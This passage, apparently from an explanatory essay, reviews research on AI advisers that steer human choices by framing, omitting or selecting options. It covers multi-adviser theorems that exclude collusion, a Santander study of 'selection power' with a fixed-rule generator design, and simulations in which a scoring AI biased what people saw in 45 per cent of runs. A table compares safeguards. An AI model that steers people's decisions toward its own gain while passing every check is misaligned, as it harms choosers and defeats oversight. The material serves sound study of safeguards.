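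Collina and colleagues assume that each adviser fixes its way of answering in advance, and that the person knows how each one answers and draws the right conclusions from their reports. In a version of the theorem that is less demanding for the person, they try out all the advisers and then use only the best one. In simulations of that version with up to six advisers, going from one adviser to two usually helped the person significantly. But the theorems allow for only one adviser changing its approach at a time, so they don't cover advisers who agree among themselves to keep quiet.

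They also tested whether a weighted mix of models can match a person's values. They made 100 versions of one model by giving it different prompts, each asking for a typical viewer's movie ratings, and compared the versions' ratings with people's average ratings. The best mix had about 71 per cent less error than the best single version, but the simple average did worse than the best single version. The theorem requires only that suitable weights exist, so nobody has to find them. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026) extends the approach to many users with different aims.

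The doctor in this model already knows of every drug, and the advisers affect only what the doctor believes about them. The result therefore applies to how an AI system describes options, not to which options it leaves out.

### Generating the options outside the AI

*Towards Selection as Power* (2026), by de la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz of the Spanish bank Santander, deals with omissions directly. It defines selection power as an agent's capacity to influence outcomes by shaping which options exist, controlling which ones people see, and framing the reasons for each. An AI system with this power can pass every check on its actions and still steer the result.

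In their design, the AI that evaluates the options cannot add or remove any. A separate program with fixed rules generates more candidates than the person needs. The AI scores them and writes reasons for and against each. Another program with fixed rules then removes candidates that break a rule or score lower than another candidate on every measure, limits how many can come from one category, and draws the final options by a weighted lottery. The person sees them in random order.

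De la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz simulated this on 15 financial tasks. Their index measured how far the most favoured option's chance of appearing exceeded an equal share, from 0, when no option has an edge, to just below 1. With every safeguard on, the index averaged 0.814, so the favourite appeared more than 81 per cent of the time. Most changes to the safeguards left the index between 0.79 and 0.83, but two stricter settings blocked every run. The scoring AI's attempts to bias what people saw succeeded in 45 per cent of runs with every safeguard on, and in 57 per cent without the limit on similar options.

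They conclude that the design stops the AI from guaranteeing a result, though not from influencing it. The simulations don't show how much the outside generator helps, because no tested version let the AI generate or omit candidates. The candidates came from a small fixed pool, no people took part, and the study didn't cover collusion. The design moves part of the composer's power to whoever writes the generator's rules. That may be an improvement, since an auditor can read fixed rules more easily than a model's reasons for leaving something out.

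### What each safeguard adds

We can compare these ideas using the chooser who values A to E at 10, 8, 6, 4 and 1, and the status quo at 3. Suppose the AI gains most from D, then C, then B, then A, and gains nothing if the chooser refuses.

| What the chooser has | Result | Chooser's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Only the right to refuse | D | 6 |
| A rival AI that gains only if its own proposal wins, and whose best plan is B | B or A | 2 at most |
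| A rival AI that gains whenever the chooser takes D | D | 6 |
| A rule to accept nothing below 8 | B | 2 |
| The same rule, when the AI has found only C, D and E | Status quo | 7 |
| The right to add C | C | 4 |

A second composer helps only if it gains from offering something different and doesn't miss the same options as the first. Two assistants whose owners profit from the same products don't meet the first condition, and Kim and colleagues' results suggest that leading models will often miss the same options.

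A rule fixed in advance works even with a single AI and doesn't require people to trust the AI's motives, so it is probably the most useful addition for routine decisions, where people know what a good proposal looks like. A commander facing a new kind of battle has less idea what standard to set, and a standard that is too high can leave only the status quo, as in the fifth row.

The right to add an option gives the chooser a better fallback. A chooser who can put C on the list has a fallback worth 6 instead of 3, so the AI can no longer get D accepted. The right also helps when every AI system has missed the same plan, a problem that a rival system or a rule can't fix. Karnofsky's tool offers a weak version, since users can change the settings but see only routes the program can find. Drexler's proposal comes closer to the full right by letting people give the planning models a rough sketch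 to start from. Kleinberg and Kleinberg's model excludes the right because its chooser can't search at all.

How useful the right to add a plan is depends on how well people can still plan without the AI. A military staff that leaves the drafting to software for years may no longer be able to draft a plan of its own.
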